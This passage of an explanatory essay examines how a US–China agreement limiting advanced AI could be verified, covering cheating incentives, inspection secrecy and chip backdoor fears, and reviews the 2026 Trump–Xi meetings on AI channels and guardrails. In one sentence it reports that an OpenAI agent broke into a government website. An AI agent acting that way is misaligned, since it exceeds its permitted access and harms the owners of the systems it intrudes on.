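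Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. They also see some risk of authoritarian abuse and concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. Readers who think extinction is a serious possibility may accept these drawbacks, but those who think AI's main dangers are hacking and fraud will find the agreement far out of proportion. Many of the same checks could still be used to enforce a milder rule.

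### Objections

Critics of any such agreement can point to the reward for cheating. If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a state might break the agreement even if it expected to be caught. In simple terms, cheating pays if

(1 − chance of detection) × gain > chance of detection × penalty.

If the gain from cheating is ten times the penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed 91 per cent to deter it. But the gain would be smaller than it appears. A secret project would have to start with whatever chips its government could hide, and if the other side discovered it early, they would resume their own project with far more equipment. A state that takes loss of control seriously would also be endangering itself by cheating. None of this would deter a government that expected a large gain and did not believe in the danger.

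Inspections could also expose military and commercial secrets. An inspector inside a data centre could learn how a rival connects its chips, which parts of the building it guards, and perhaps how to steal a model. States have some reason to fear this, because in the 1990s American agencies used a United Nations inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Nuclear specialists have worked on a partial solution. Britain and Norway jointly designed a detector that could examine a sealed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether the plutonium inside met agreed criteria. Baker and colleagues want AI verification to work similarly, with devices that analyse sensitive data privately and report only whether it matches what was declared. They would check only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so most companies and universities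 would be unaffected. Military data centres are the hardest case, because exempting them would create the best place to cheat.

Fast algorithmic progress makes any fixed limit on compute less effective over time, as in the earlier example of Biden's reporting rule. The parties could lower the limit regularly, as the draft agreement allows, but they would have to negotiate each reduction. They could also base the rule on what models can do, if they trusted each other's tests.

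Finally, neither side trusts the other's hardware. Beijing has already accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a monitoring device from Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine open designs, then scan finished chips to check that they match. Separate devices attached to existing chips would avoid part of the problem because the two countries could build and inspect them together. Inspection would work best with large batches, since each side could take random samples home to dismantle. But millions of chips already in use come from suppliers that one side or the other distrusts, and the least secure might have to be replaced.

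### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials have not reached the point where these objections matter. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each time their governments' accounts of the meeting differed on AI.

After the Beijing summit in May, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that he was confirming earlier remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But the White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran without mentioning AI. Trump told reporters on the flight home, however, that AI guardrails had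 been on the agenda, according to The Next Web.

In July, officials expected to hold the first AI talks of Trump's presidency before Xi's visit to Washington in late September (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). The visit produced the clearest texts so far, one from each government. China's version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It establishes a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but uses "Super Intelligence" where China's uses "AI".

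The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless for a hotline, but a treaty could not limit something the parties had not defined.

An incident channel is much weaker than verification because each government decides what to report and can report only what it knows. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website. Still, a channel can come before stricter arrangements, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before SALT I.

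Trump's comments at the end of the September visit offered less hope of inspections. He said America would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Agreed verification requires states to open up to each other, although he may have been thinking of sharing technology rather than admitting inspectors.

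The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted about an hour. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI and a plan for stable relations (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that day that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*).

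Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. The remark does not strictly contradict Trump's speech, since a deal between two countries is not global regulation.

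Bessent was more specific that day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese wording given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a general proposal rather than an agreement about armed forces.

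| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold a dialogue on AI | No mention in the official summary, though Trump and Bessent spoke of AI |
| Washington, September | AI dialogue and incident channel | The same, under the name "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | More cooperation, and a call to keep AI under human control | Humans in military decisions (Bessent), "joint guardrails" (Trump) |

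None of these statements provides for verification. They don't require either side to declare its chips or data centres, allow inspections or refrain from interfering with the other's monitoring. The reported rule on military decisions would also be extremely hard to check, because nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply followed it.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. As a first step towards verification, they could exchange lists of their largest data centres and promise not to hide them from satellites. This would require no new technology or on-site inspections. America would reveal little new information, because permits and company announcements already disclose most of its large sites,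 but China would have to reveal considerably more.
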